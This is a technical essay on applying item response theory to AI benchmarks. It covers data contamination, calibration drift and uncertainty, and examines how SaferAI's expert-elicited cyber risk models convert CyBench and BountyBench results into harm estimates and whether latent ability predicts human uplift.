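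Qu and colleagues argue that contaminated items should count for less, but an analyst first has to identify them. The analyst can estimate ability separately from items published before and after the model's training data ended, with both sets on the same scale. A much higher estimate from the older items suggests contamination, although it may also mean that the newer items cover different skills. Improbable patterns of answers can help detect a partial leak, but not one that covers the whole test. Private items are the best protection, as long as evaluators replace those that become public.

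### Old calibrations

Even without leaks, item parameters can go out of date. If developers teach a new generation of models to use a calculator, arithmetic items may become much easier for them while logic items stay just as hard. Under the old calibration, this will look like a rise in general ability. If all the items in a test discriminate equally and half have become 0.6 units easier, the ability estimates for the new models will be about 0.3 units too high.

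*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* warns that its shortened tests may not remain informative for future models. Gilda and Gilda propose giving benchmark results "validity windows", because the results expire as leaks accumulate and conditions change. To apply this to IRT, evaluators would publish the names and dates of the calibration models alongside the item parameters, and set a date for the next check.

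The check can follow the same steps as the comparison between languages, with older and newer models in place of the two languages. Items whose difficulty has shifted then need new parameters or should be removed from the test. Rerunning a few old models helps separate changes in the models from changes in the testing procedure, but only if the old models are unchanged. Providers can alter the software or numerical precision behind an online model without changing its name, so a stored copy of an open-weight model is a safer reference.

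### What an honest interval includes

The software's standard error usually measures only how much a model's estimated ability would vary if it answered similar, independent items whose parameters were known exactly. The SWE-bench results show how much the uncertainty can grow when other sources of variation are included. Among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, *Model or Scaffold?* estimated a variance of 0.85 between scaffolds and 0.31 between particular pairings of model and scaffold. The next table combines these with the median standard error of 0.14 by summing the squares and taking the square root. The last column shows the resulting 95% interval for the model's chance of solving a task when that chance is estimated at 50%.

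| Sources of uncertainty | Standard deviation | Range for the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Software's standard error only | 0.14 | 43% to 57% |
| Also the particular pairing | 0.57 | 25% to 75% |
| Also an unknown scaffold | 1.09 | 11% to 89% |

The last row is rough, because there were only 10 scaffolds and their effect was not statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, the study's estimates for scaffold and pairing were smaller and together imply a standard deviation of about 0.57. Even with these smaller estimates, the software's figure is far too small for someone who wants to know what the model can do when a stranger uses it. The table also leaves out errors in the task difficulties, which the study took as known when calculating its standard errors.

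An analyst with access to the individual answers can include more of these sources by resampling:

1. Redraw the families of calibration models and the groups of related items at random, with replacement.
2. Refit the item parameters with suitable priors and place them on the original scale.
3. Estimate the ability of the model of interest from a randomly chosen run, drawing from different prompts and scaffolds if they are available.
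4. Repeat this several hundred times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

Leaked items and outdated item parameters bias the estimate, and resampling the same data will not reveal that bias. To check for it, the analyst can repeat the procedure without the suspect items, then again with only recent calibration models, and report how far the interval moves. Changing the prior shows how much of the precision comes from the model's answers rather than from the prior. If a model solved every item, the analyst should report only a lower bound on its ability.

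## How do risk models link benchmark results to harm today?

AI developers mostly use benchmark results to decide when to add safeguards. Their safety frameworks describe a dangerous level of capability, and the developers act if a model's test results reach it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, several companies also map out how attackers might use AI, which helps them choose what to test and which safeguards to build. Neither practice requires them to estimate how much harm a model would cause.

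The research organization SaferAI has published the most explicit attempt to link benchmark results to harm. It described a small pilot in March 2025, then published a general method and nine risk models for cyberattacks in December 2025. The closest comparable work is from GovAI, a research center for AI governance, whose *Threat Modeling* page lists reports from December 2025 to July 2026 on bioterrorism, cybercrime damages, computer worms and attacks on the US power grid. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which sets out SaferAI's method, describes earlier GovAI work on bioterrorism and worms as starting from hypothetical test results. For example, GovAI asked how much more likely an epidemic would become if AI raised the share of science undergraduates who could complete a dangerous laboratory task by 10 percentage points. SaferAI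 starts from a model's actual benchmark results and shows each step from those results to a harm parameter, so readers can check each step.

### A pilot with one harm parameter

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to estimate how a language model's help would change a criminal group's chance of successfully creating and deploying malware, a single step in an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% for a group without a model.

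The experts based their estimates on five tasks from CyBench, a set of hacking challenges. CyBench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, and the pilot used this *first solve time* to measure difficulty. For each task, the experts imagined a model that could solve it but nothing harder. They read a description, wrote an estimate, discussed it in a group and revised it, all within 15 minutes.

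The experts put the group's chance of success at 30–35% with the models of that time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. These ranges come from only five people. SaferAI invited twenty experts, seven completed the exercise, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

The experts worked in two groups that reached very different conclusions. The next table shows the average of the revised estimates from the five people with a published answer for every task.

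| First solve time of the hardest task the model can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve complex problems would help them a great deal. Group B argued that hacking challenges are neat, isolated puzzles, that real operations involve many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a language model. With the rest of the risk model unchanged, group A's answer for the hardest task would nearly triple expected harm, and group B's would raise it by about half.

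Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more challenges of the same kind would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what success on such a challenge implies about real attacks. They recommend tests that more closely resemble the real task, such as trials that compare how people perform with and without a model.

Group A also gave a lower estimate for the 123-minute task than for the 42-minute one. One member thought the longer task was more tedious and required less creativity. So the experts did not always treat a longer solve time as a sign of more skill. The order of the tasks may also have affected the estimates, since some participants said that seeing ever harder tasks had inclined them to raise their estimate each time.

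### Nine risk models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach from one step to whole attacks. Their nine scenarios range from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's cyber unit. Two concern ransomware, against smaller and larger companies, and two concern the disruption of smaller and larger infrastructure operators. Each scenario uses the same formula:

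expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The first step is to estimate these parameters for attackers without useful AI, using incident reports, crime statistics and expert review. To check whether reviewers would notice mistakes, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

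The chance of success is itself a product. If an attack has *n* necessary steps, and *B* is the model's level on the relevant benchmark, then

*P*(success) = *P*(*s*₁ | *B*) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *B*) × … × *P*(*sₙ* | *sₙ*₋₁, *B*)

Each factor is the chance of completing one step, given that the previous step succeeded and the model is at that level. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, combines these conditional probabilities. Small changes at each step compound. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of success, 3.1% of attacks succeed, and if each has a 60% chance, 7.8% do. If AI also raised the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per successful attack by 30% each, expected harm would be about 5.5 times as high.

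SaferAI assigned each parameter to either CyBench or BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities from programs that pay people for finding them. Experts estimate each parameter at about five benchmark levels, each defined by one task. SaferAI tells them to assume that the model solves this task more than nine times in ten, solves easier tasks too, and usually fails harder ones. This *hardest-task rule* summarizes a model by the most difficult benchmark task it can reliably solve.

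The rule makes the experts' work manageable because they can inspect a concrete task, which is easier to think about than a score of 48%, and need only a few estimates per parameter. Even so, a panel for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, had to estimate ten parameters at five levels. Each of the 50 estimates consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two limits. SaferAI approached 43 experts for this panel, and nine took part.

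For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI got its estimates by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then looked for implausible values.

Monte Carlo sampling turns all these estimates into a distribution of expected annual harm:

1. Fix the model's level on each benchmark.
2. Pick one expert at random.
3. For every parameter, draw a value from a distribution fitted to that expert's best guess and range.
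4. Multiply the values to get one possible figure for expected annual harm.
5. Repeat many times.

Drawing all the values from the same expert keeps that expert's estimates together. For example, if an expert is pessimistic about both the number of attackers and the damage, the simulation includes that combination.

AI at the level of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. According to Murray and colleagues, expected harm fell in those two because the simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and because the experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline estimates.

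The bounds of an estimate affect expected harm because the simulation uses the whole distribution. For quantities with no natural upper limit, SaferAI fits a distribution with lower bound *l*, most likely value *m* and upper bound *u*, whose mean is (*l* + 4*m* + *u*)/6. If the most likely number of attackers is 20 and the bounds are 10 and 120, the mean is 35. If the bounds are 10 and 30, the mean is 20, and expected harm would be 43% lower even though the most likely number is the same.

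The simulated experts can be compared with human experts in only one scenario. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities such as attacker numbers were up to 70% lower. The simulated panel therefore predicted a much smaller increase in total harm, and at some levels the two panels differed by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, although the prompt told them that the model could also solve the easier tasks.

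The human experts also disagreed with each other, especially about quantities, where their disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. One expert gave the same estimate at every level of a parameter. Another gave a value only a third of the baseline, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline.

### How a test result becomes a level

The experts' estimates apply to an imaginary model that solves every task up to a certain point and none beyond it. Real models don't have such a clean cutoff, so SaferAI needs a way to convert their results.

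BountyBench has no reliable difficulty ratings, so SaferAI asked a language model to rank 47 of its tasks in four different ways, such as by repeatedly picking the easiest task left. It combined the four lists by adding up each task's positions, and one expert checked part of the result. When the risk models were built, the best system that SaferAI knew of was OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model o3. It had solved five tasks, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The conversion adds these ranks:

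3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113

SaferAI then finds the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that total. The first 14 ranks add up to 105 and the first 15 add up to 120, so SaferAI treats the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. The system had solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones.

Other conversions of the same five successes would have been equally defensible. The table shows where each would place the system. The simulated panel gave estimates for ten BountyBench tasks and the human panel for five, so each position has to be rounded down to the nearest task that the panel considered.

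| Conversion | Position | Task used for the simulated panel | Task used for the human panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks solved | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of ranks (SaferAI) | 14 | 14 | 3 or 13 |
| Hardest task solved | 41 | 40 | 31 |

The double entry comes from an inconsistency in the report. In the worked example, Murray and colleagues say that the human panel's "librechat" task, named after the software it concerns, has rank 13, so a system at position 14 would be able to solve it. But their list of selected tasks gives it rank 16. The full ranking has a different librechat task at each position, and the description in the list matches the one at 16. If the experts saw that task, the system had not reached it, and the human estimates for AI in late 2025 should have come from the task at rank 3. The published estimates would then be one level too high on every parameter that depends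 on BountyBench.

Adding ranks also gives extra credit for solving harder tasks. A system that solved only tasks 1 to 5 would get position 5, while one that solved only tasks 43 to 47 would get position 20. The Rasch formula would give both the same estimated ability. The second system's results would be a reason to doubt the ranking, or to check whether the answers had leaked.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% on the 37 CyBench tasks that Anthropic ran, or about 20 tasks. SaferAI ranks 42 tasks and assumed that the model would have failed the five that Anthropic left out, which gives 20/42, or about 48%. SaferAI then treated the model as able to solve the 20 tasks with the shortest solve times. The fastest human team took 45 minutes to solve the 20th.

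The simulated panel had given estimates for task 19, which is almost the same level. The human panel had considered only tasks 3, 11, 24, 34 and 38, so the model dropped to task 11, which took people 11 minutes. With the human panel, any CyBench score from 26% to 55% leads to the same harm estimate. Solving one more task, for a total of 24 out of 42, moves a model up to the next level, task 24.

Murray and colleagues also tried two conversions based on groups of tasks. All three conversions put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at task 11 for the human panel. For the simulated panel, two gave task 19 and one gave task 11. The agreement for the human panel is limited evidence that the conversions are similar, because the gap between tasks 11 and 24 is wide enough to hide large differences between them.

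Each conversion can also be wrong about how reliable a model is. The experts imagined a model that solves its hardest task more than nine times in ten, but the BountyBench results counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. A model with a one-in-three chance on each attempt would pass that test about 70% of the time. Murray and colleagues say this scoring slightly overstates the model's capability. They also think their figures probably understate what the best AI of the time could do, because the BountyBench leaderboard did not yet include newer models.

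### The assumption behind the hardest-task rule

The rule assumes, as Murray and colleagues state openly, that a model that solves a difficult task also solves all the easier ones. Psychometricians call a test with this property a *Guttman scale*, after Louis Guttman, who developed the idea in the 1940s. If we sort the tasks by difficulty and the models by ability, the correct answers in the response matrix form a staircase with no gaps. We can then infer from the hardest task a model solved which other tasks it solved.

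A Guttman scale is the limit of the two-parameter formula, *P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), as discrimination *a* approaches infinity. A model whose ability θ is half a unit above a task's difficulty *b* has a 62% chance of solving the task when *a* = 1, 92% when *a* = 5 and 99.3% when *a* = 10. In the limit, the curve becomes a vertical step, so the model solves every task with difficulty below its ability and none above it.

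Real items are far from this limit. Suppose four tasks have difficulties of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, all with *a* = 1.5. A model with an ability of 0 has about a 23% chance of failing one task and solving a harder one. With 40 tasks spread over the same range, this would almost certainly happen.

The assumption that tasks form a Guttman scale, on which a model that fails one task also fails every harder one, was a reasonable approximation for early results on CyBench. Most of the first eight models that its developers tested solved some tasks that took people up to 11 minutes, and none solved a longer one without guidance. By late 2025 the cutoff was less sharp. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 99% of the tasks that took people less than 21 minutes, 50% of those that took 21 to 90 minutes, and 14% of the longer ones. On a Guttman scale, a model that failed half the middle group would solve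 none of the longest tasks.

On BountyBench, the assumption fails badly for the one system that SaferAI converted. The system's five successes had an average rank of 22.6, close to the average of 24 for all 47 tasks, so the ranking gave almost no information about which tasks the system would solve. Five successes are too few to judge the ranking in general, and the system may not have tried all 47 tasks, since its published score of 12.5% corresponds to five out of 40. Still, a ranking that a language model produced from task descriptions needs checking against actual systems' results. NIST found that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to measured difficulty, which is another reason to check.

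If the assumption is violated, a harm estimate can be too low or too high. It may be too low if it is based on task 14 but the attacker's bottleneck resembles task 41, which the system also solved. It may be too high if the bottleneck resembles one of the twelve easier tasks that the system did not solve. The experts cannot correct for this because they never see which tasks the system solved.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that models may not pass the tasks in the assumed order. They mention latent variable models, the family that includes IRT, as future work, mainly to combine several benchmarks. Each parameter currently depends on only one benchmark, because using two with five levels each would require 25 estimates per parameter instead of five.

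### CyBench in late 2026

SaferAI chose its benchmarks partly because models had not yet saturated them, but Claude Mythos Preview got a perfect score on CyBench in Anthropic's tests in April 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. The pilot's range of 40–65% was a forecast about a future model when SaferAI published it, but as of December 2026 it applies to models that already exist.

The conversion is also awkward for models with high scores. Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran, but SaferAI's ranking has 42. If we count the missing seven as failures, as SaferAI did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview scores 83% and reaches task 35. The human panel's estimate would then come from task 34, its second-highest level. If we count them as successes, the estimate comes from task 38, the highest level. Counting them as successes seems more sensible for a model that solved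 every task it tried, but either way the harm estimate depends on an assumption about tasks for which Anthropic reported no result.

There are no levels above task 38, so any further rise in the harm estimate will have to come from BountyBench or a new benchmark. A new benchmark means asking the experts again.

### Should experts estimate the total directly?

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider their risk models more useful for comparisons, such as which parts of an attack AI helps with most. Their estimates assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities, with no refusals or other safeguards in the way. The risk models also hold defenses constant and ignore any benefit defenders get from AI. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, although some of the scenarios depend on it.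 Rare but very costly attacks may be underrepresented because the experts gave ranges for average values. Nobody has yet validated the risk models against real incidents.

Some critics object to the whole procedure and think experts should instead directly estimate the annual damage a new model will cause, using everything known about it. They doubt that benchmark scores are much help in predicting the impact of a model such as Mythos Preview. They also argue that multiplying fixed parameters leaves out the most important reactions. Many more criminals will attempt an attack if it becomes very profitable, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defense and governments may intervene. An expert who estimates the total can roughly account for these reactions, but one who estimates each step separately cannot.

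SaferAI's researchers reply that narrow questions are easier to answer. People who estimate a total may each have a different attack in mind, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. The researchers cite older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved experts' estimates, but admit the results may not carry over to AI risk. A single total also doesn't show which step of an attack AI helps with most, and a defender with a limited budget needs to know that.

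The modelers concede several of their critics' points. They treat their parameters as independent of each other, so a rise in profits does not attract more attackers in the model. They say that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the current approach, and they are working on adding more realistic tests, incident reports and other evidence. They also accept that errors in combining the parts could cancel the benefit of asking narrower questions.

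The pilot gives each side some support. It asked about a single step, which is about as narrow as such questions get, yet the two groups' answers for the hardest task differed by 34 percentage points. But the narrow question made it possible to find out why they disagreed. If the same five people had estimated only annual damage, their views on hacking challenges would have been mixed up with their views on the number of criminals and the cost of an attack.

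Critics and defenders could test their positions by having one panel estimate the total directly and another estimate the parts, then comparing both results with later losses. Neither approach has a record of successfully forecasting AI-related losses, so until someone makes that comparison, the case for each depends on how plausible its reasoning is. SaferAI would like to use both approaches and adjust the detailed models in light of the direct estimates, but has so far lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

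## Does latent ability predict outcomes outside the test?

Basing harm estimates on latent ability makes sense only if latent ability predicts something beyond the test answers used to estimate it. It should also predict better than percent correct, which is easier to calculate and explain. Most of the evidence is about predicting scores on other benchmarks. A little is about how long a task a model can complete, and almost none is about what people achieve with a model's help or the losses that follow.

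### Unseen questions and benchmarks

Hofmann and colleagues found that ability predicted a model's rank on a second benchmark better than accuracy did, but each pair of benchmarks targeted the same capability. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested prediction over a much wider range. They gave 65 language models the same 109,564 items from 163 tasks, including mathematics, coding, medicine and law. They then repeated this procedure for 20 random splits of the models:

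1. Calibrate the items on 55 models' answers to every task.
2. Give each of the other ten models a few items from 16 of the tasks.
3. Estimate each model's abilities from those answers, using a formula with one general ability and a few more specific ones.
4. Predict its percent correct on 112 tasks from which it has answered nothing.

After 16 adaptively chosen items, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and after 128 items by less than 6. Some of this error is unavoidable because the researchers checked each prediction against 128 items. Even someone who knew that a model's true success rate was 80% would be off by about 2.8 points on average.

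Percent correct is a weak baseline here because a model has no score on a task it has never attempted, so the baseline predicts the training models' average for every new model, strong or weak. A stronger baseline was a regression that predicted a model's score on each new task directly from its right and wrong answers, without estimating latent ability. When the researchers chose the items in advance, IRT did better than this regression until the models had answered 1,024 items. The baselines did not include a regression on the model's overall percent correct, so the results don't show how much of IRT's success a simple average could match.

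Percent correct is a fairer baseline within a single task. The next table shows the average error, in percentage points, of Krumdick and colleagues' predictions of a model's score on held-out items from the same task.

| Method | 4 items | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct, adjusted towards other models' average | 14.1 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Regression on individual answers | 8.9 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
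| One-parameter IRT | 10.0 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Two-parameter IRT | 7.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| IRT with several abilities | 7.4 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

IRT's large advantage after a few items shrinks to a small one after 128. Part of this advantage comes from choosing informative items, since each method used the item selection that worked best for it. The regression also beats percent correct by a wide margin, so much of the benefit comes from knowing how other models did on each item.

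Modeling several abilities instead of one can improve predictions for specialized models. Qwen2-Math-7B, which its developer trained for mathematics, was the hardest model to predict, and the extra abilities greatly reduced the error in predicting it after only 16 items. After 128 items, they improved predictions for almost every model. But the tasks were short questions with clear answers, and the main analysis left out models that reason at length before answering. Krumdick and colleagues acknowledge that long tasks with many steps may require abilities that their items don't measure.

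These methods also need other models' answers to the items they predict, and perhaps no model has been tested on an attacker's task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this problem by rating what each task demands. They wrote 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences, and had a language model use them to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. For each of 15 models, they trained a program to predict whether the model would answer an item correctly, using the item's ratings and how hard its answer is to guess.

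The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that an item the model solved had a higher forecast than an item it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1. The average was 0.84 on items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Percent correct would score 0.5 because it assigns every item the same chance of success. For a more demanding comparison, the researchers trained a language model to predict success from the question text. It matched the ratings on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new tasks, and its accuracy fell much further on new benchmarks.

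This is good evidence for describing tasks by their demands, but only indirect evidence that latent ability predicts outcomes. The forecasts came from a program trained on each model's own successes and failures, not from the ability estimates that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues derived separately. An analyst rating hacking tasks this way would also have to check the ratings, because SaferAI's ranking of BountyBench tasks, which also came from a language model, predicted one system's results poorly.

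### Larger models and repeated attempts

Developers also want to forecast how a model will perform before they train it. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) used small models trained on 25 different data mixtures to predict which mixtures would work best for a larger one. The largest model had a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They calibrated the questions on five mixtures and estimated ability for the other 20 from only 50 questions per benchmark. Ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so they could extend the line to the larger model and convert its predicted ability into a score.

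Truong and colleagues compared this IRT method with the traditional one, which predicts the score from a model's training error. They tested each method with right-or-wrong answers and with the probability a model assigned to the correct option. IRT with probabilities was the best method on four of the ten benchmarks. On three others, it tied with the traditional method using probabilities, and both beat the versions using right-or-wrong answers, so the improvement on those three came from the probabilities rather than from IRT. On the remaining three, IRT with probabilities showed no reliable trend, which they attribute to items that are too alike in difficulty and discrimination.

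In another experiment, closer to what a risk analyst needs, the researchers estimated each model's ability from the easier half of a benchmark and used it to predict the model's score on the harder half. The predictions followed the actual scores closely, as did predictions from one science test to a harder one. This suggests that easy tasks can help distinguish between models before the models start to succeed on hard ones. However, the researchers did not compare these predictions with predictions from percent correct on the easy half. They also needed other models' answers to calibrate the hard items, so the method can't estimate the difficulty of a dangerous task that no model has solved.

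Attackers can also try the same thing many times. If a model solves item *j* with probability *Pⱼ* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *Pⱼ*)*ᵏ*

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row. An analyst who relied on the observed success rate of 0% would then predict that any number of further attempts would all fail, although at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. IRT can give a better estimate of *Pⱼ* by using the model's results on other items.

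Truong and colleagues tested this on 12 models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 attempts at each. Using 50 attempts per question, IRT predicted success over many attempts more accurately than observed success rates did for nearly every pairing of model and benchmark. They call this evidence preliminary. They also removed the questions that models rarely solved, where an analyst would most need help.

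### Longer tasks and professional work

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Ho and colleagues tested whether latent ability on their scale of 38 linked benchmarks predicts the time horizons that METR has measured. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of time horizon on about 60% of the models, then checked it on the rest. The result was an R² of 0.85, which means that the line accounted for 85% of the variation. The formula is

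time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

where *C* is latent ability. In minutes, this gives about 4 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (*C* = 1.60) and about 180 for GPT-5 (*C* = 2.65).

Most single benchmarks did worse than latent ability. GPQA Diamond, with its scores converted to log-odds, had an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Six benchmarks beat latent ability, including FrontierMath with 0.97, but none had results for more than 13 of the models. FrontierMath had results for about ten, which left only about four to check the line. Even the check for latent ability used only about ten models.

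This comparison favors latent ability because it combines many benchmarks, and any sensible combination would reduce the noise in the individual scores. Suppose that benchmarks all measure one ability plus unrelated noise, and that any two have a correlation of 0.73, the median that Epoch AI found. One benchmark then accounts for 73% of the variation in ability. A plain average of *k* standardized scores accounts for

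0.73*k*/(1 + 0.73(*k* − 1))

which is 93% for five benchmarks. If ability itself accounts for 90% of the variation in log time horizon, one benchmark would have an R² of 0.66 and the average of five would have 0.84. These figures are close to the 0.62 and 0.85 that Ho and colleagues found, but the calculation does not use IRT at all.

The benchmarks also covered different sets of models, which makes their R² values hard to compare. If the log time horizons have a variance of 1 and the prediction errors have a variance of 0.15, R² is 0.85. If a benchmark covers only models whose log time horizons have a variance of 0.25, R² falls to 0.40 even though the prediction errors are the same size.

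A fair test would use the same models throughout and compare latent ability with an average of standardized scores. It should also include release date, because newer models tend to have both higher scores and longer time horizons.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) made a similar comparison with a different outcome. Zhu used the scores of 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) on the same 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks resemble professional work or multi-step tool use, and Zhu predicted scores on each of these from the other 11. The latent scores came from factor analysis, which is related to IRT but uses overall benchmark scores instead of answers to individual questions.

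| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.46 |
| Average of standardized scores | 0.77 |
| First factor alone | 0.11 |
| Three factors | 0.81 |

Three factors predicted outcomes only slightly better than the average did. The improvement was statistically clear with the best-fitting prediction methods, but the average did better with methods that use decision trees.

Zhu rotated the factors, so the first one probably represents a cluster of related benchmarks instead of general ability. A general factor would be almost identical to the average benchmark score, because the benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79. The result for the first factor is therefore probably not strong evidence against using a single latent ability.

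When every model has taken every benchmark, a single latent ability can predict little better than a simple average of each model's scores. Its advantage should be greater when models have taken different benchmarks, but nobody seems to have tested how much this improves predictions of time horizon.

Predictions from latent ability can also change when someone updates the scale. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant predicted time horizons from ability estimates read off a chart Anthropic published. Anthropic later published a new chart, and the consultant repeated the analysis in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. The prediction for Claude Mythos Preview fell from 40.3 hours to 33.8, and the one for Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 18.8 to 15.4.

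### What people achieve with a model

A time horizon describes what a model can do on its own, but many harm parameters depend on what a person can do with the model's help. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) studied this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, using harmless questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They analyzed answers from 667 people who worked first alone and then with one of two models that are now old. People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly.

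| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score alone | 71% | 39% |
| Estimated gain for people using it | 24 points | 16 points |

Both models raised people's scores. The difference in uplift between them was not statistically clear, and it was much smaller than the gap between the models' own scores. If people had simply copied the models' answers, GPT-4o would have raised their score by about 15 points and Llama would have lowered it by about 16.

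The results also depended on the user. Riedl and Weidmann used IRT to estimate each person's ability to work alone and ability to work with AI, and found that the two were related but distinct. The gains were largest for people who did worst alone. If the same is true of attackers, a harm estimate needs to account for their skill as well as the model's. But a study of two models can't show whether latent ability predicts uplift better than percent correct, because any measure that gives the two models different scores can fit two points perfectly.

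*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is closer to a dangerous use. It compared novices with and without language models on computer-based biology tasks and recorded their scores, confidence and completion times. Outcomes like these are separate from the models' own benchmark results, so they could test both predictors, but this would require uplift estimates for many models.

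No published study appears to test whether language models' latent ability predicts human uplift, incidents or losses better than percent correct does. Incidents and losses would be especially hard to use. Victims rarely know which model an attacker used, if any, and losses also depend on the number of attackers and the quality of defenses. Because models improve every year, almost any measure of their ability would also correlate with rising losses, even if the models had not caused the rise.

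A randomized trial would be a cleaner test:

1. Choose about ten models from several developers, including some that percent correct and latent ability rank differently.
2. Before the trial, calculate both measures from the same benchmark answers, along with an average of standardized scores. Use item parameters calibrated on other models, and publish the analysis plan.
3. Randomly assign people to work with one of the models, or with none, on a safe imitation of a harmful task. Record refusals separately, because they can reduce uplift without reducing ability.
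4. Have judges who don't know the assignments decide who succeeded.
5. For each measure, fit the same type of curve to the results, leaving out one developer's models at a time, and predict the success rates for the models left out.
6. Compare the prediction errors.

The choice of models matters because a trial can't show which of two measures predicts outcomes better if both make the same predictions for the models tested. Researchers should also repeat the analysis with some benchmark results removed, to mimic the missing results that evaluators face in practice.

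Such a trial would need many participants. Suppose 50 people work with each of ten models and about 30% succeed. The standard error of each success rate is then about 6.5 percentage points. If one measure predicts every rate exactly and the other is off by 5 points each time, the trial would favor the better measure about 89% of the time. If the other is off by only 2 points, this falls to about 69%, compared with 50% by chance. These figures are optimistic because they ignore errors in fitting the curves.

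Researchers could spread the cost over successive uplift trials that use the same task and test a few models each. Every trial would need its own control group, and at least one model would have to be in every trial so that researchers could tell whether the participants or conditions had changed.

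## How could harm estimates depend on latent ability?

Until someone runs such trials, an analyst who wants a harm parameter to depend on latent ability has to ask experts how the two are related. No published risk model seems to do this from start to finish. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that the field has no consensus on the state of the art.

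But the parts exist. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose predicting uplift with a regression on a model's raw scores on several benchmarks. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a monitoring framework that turns an estimate of an AI system's hidden state, together with its uncertainty, into a risk rating between 0 and 1. Whoever applies it has to calibrate that conversion. In SaferAI's general method, Murray and colleagues draw a line through experts' estimates at several capability levels and read off the values in between. An analyst could combine these ideas with IRT in five steps:

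1. Calibrate items that test skills relevant to the harm.
2. Choose several ability levels, describe each one to experts by the tasks a model at that level can solve, and ask for the value of the harm parameter.
3. Fit a rising curve *g*(θ) to the answers.
4. Average the curve over the uncertainty in a new model's ability.
5. Revise the result when data on real incidents arrive.

The example in these steps uses invented numbers. Its harm parameter is a criminal group's chance of completing one step of an attack on a company's network.

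### Choosing and calibrating the items

Items that closely resemble the harmful task are usually scarce, so the analyst has to decide how many general items to add. For example, *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated 12 commercial models' knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry using 3,773 multiple-choice questions, but only 304 of them concerned specific hazards. The rest tested the ordinary science that someone would need first.

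The models ranked similarly on the 304 hazard questions and on the whole set, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The leader changed from GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the gap of 1.3 percentage points was half the standard error. Eleven of the 12 models did worse on the hazard questions, by up to 7.3 points. A harm curve depends on the level of ability as well as the ranking, so a set of mostly general questions could make models look more dangerous than they are.

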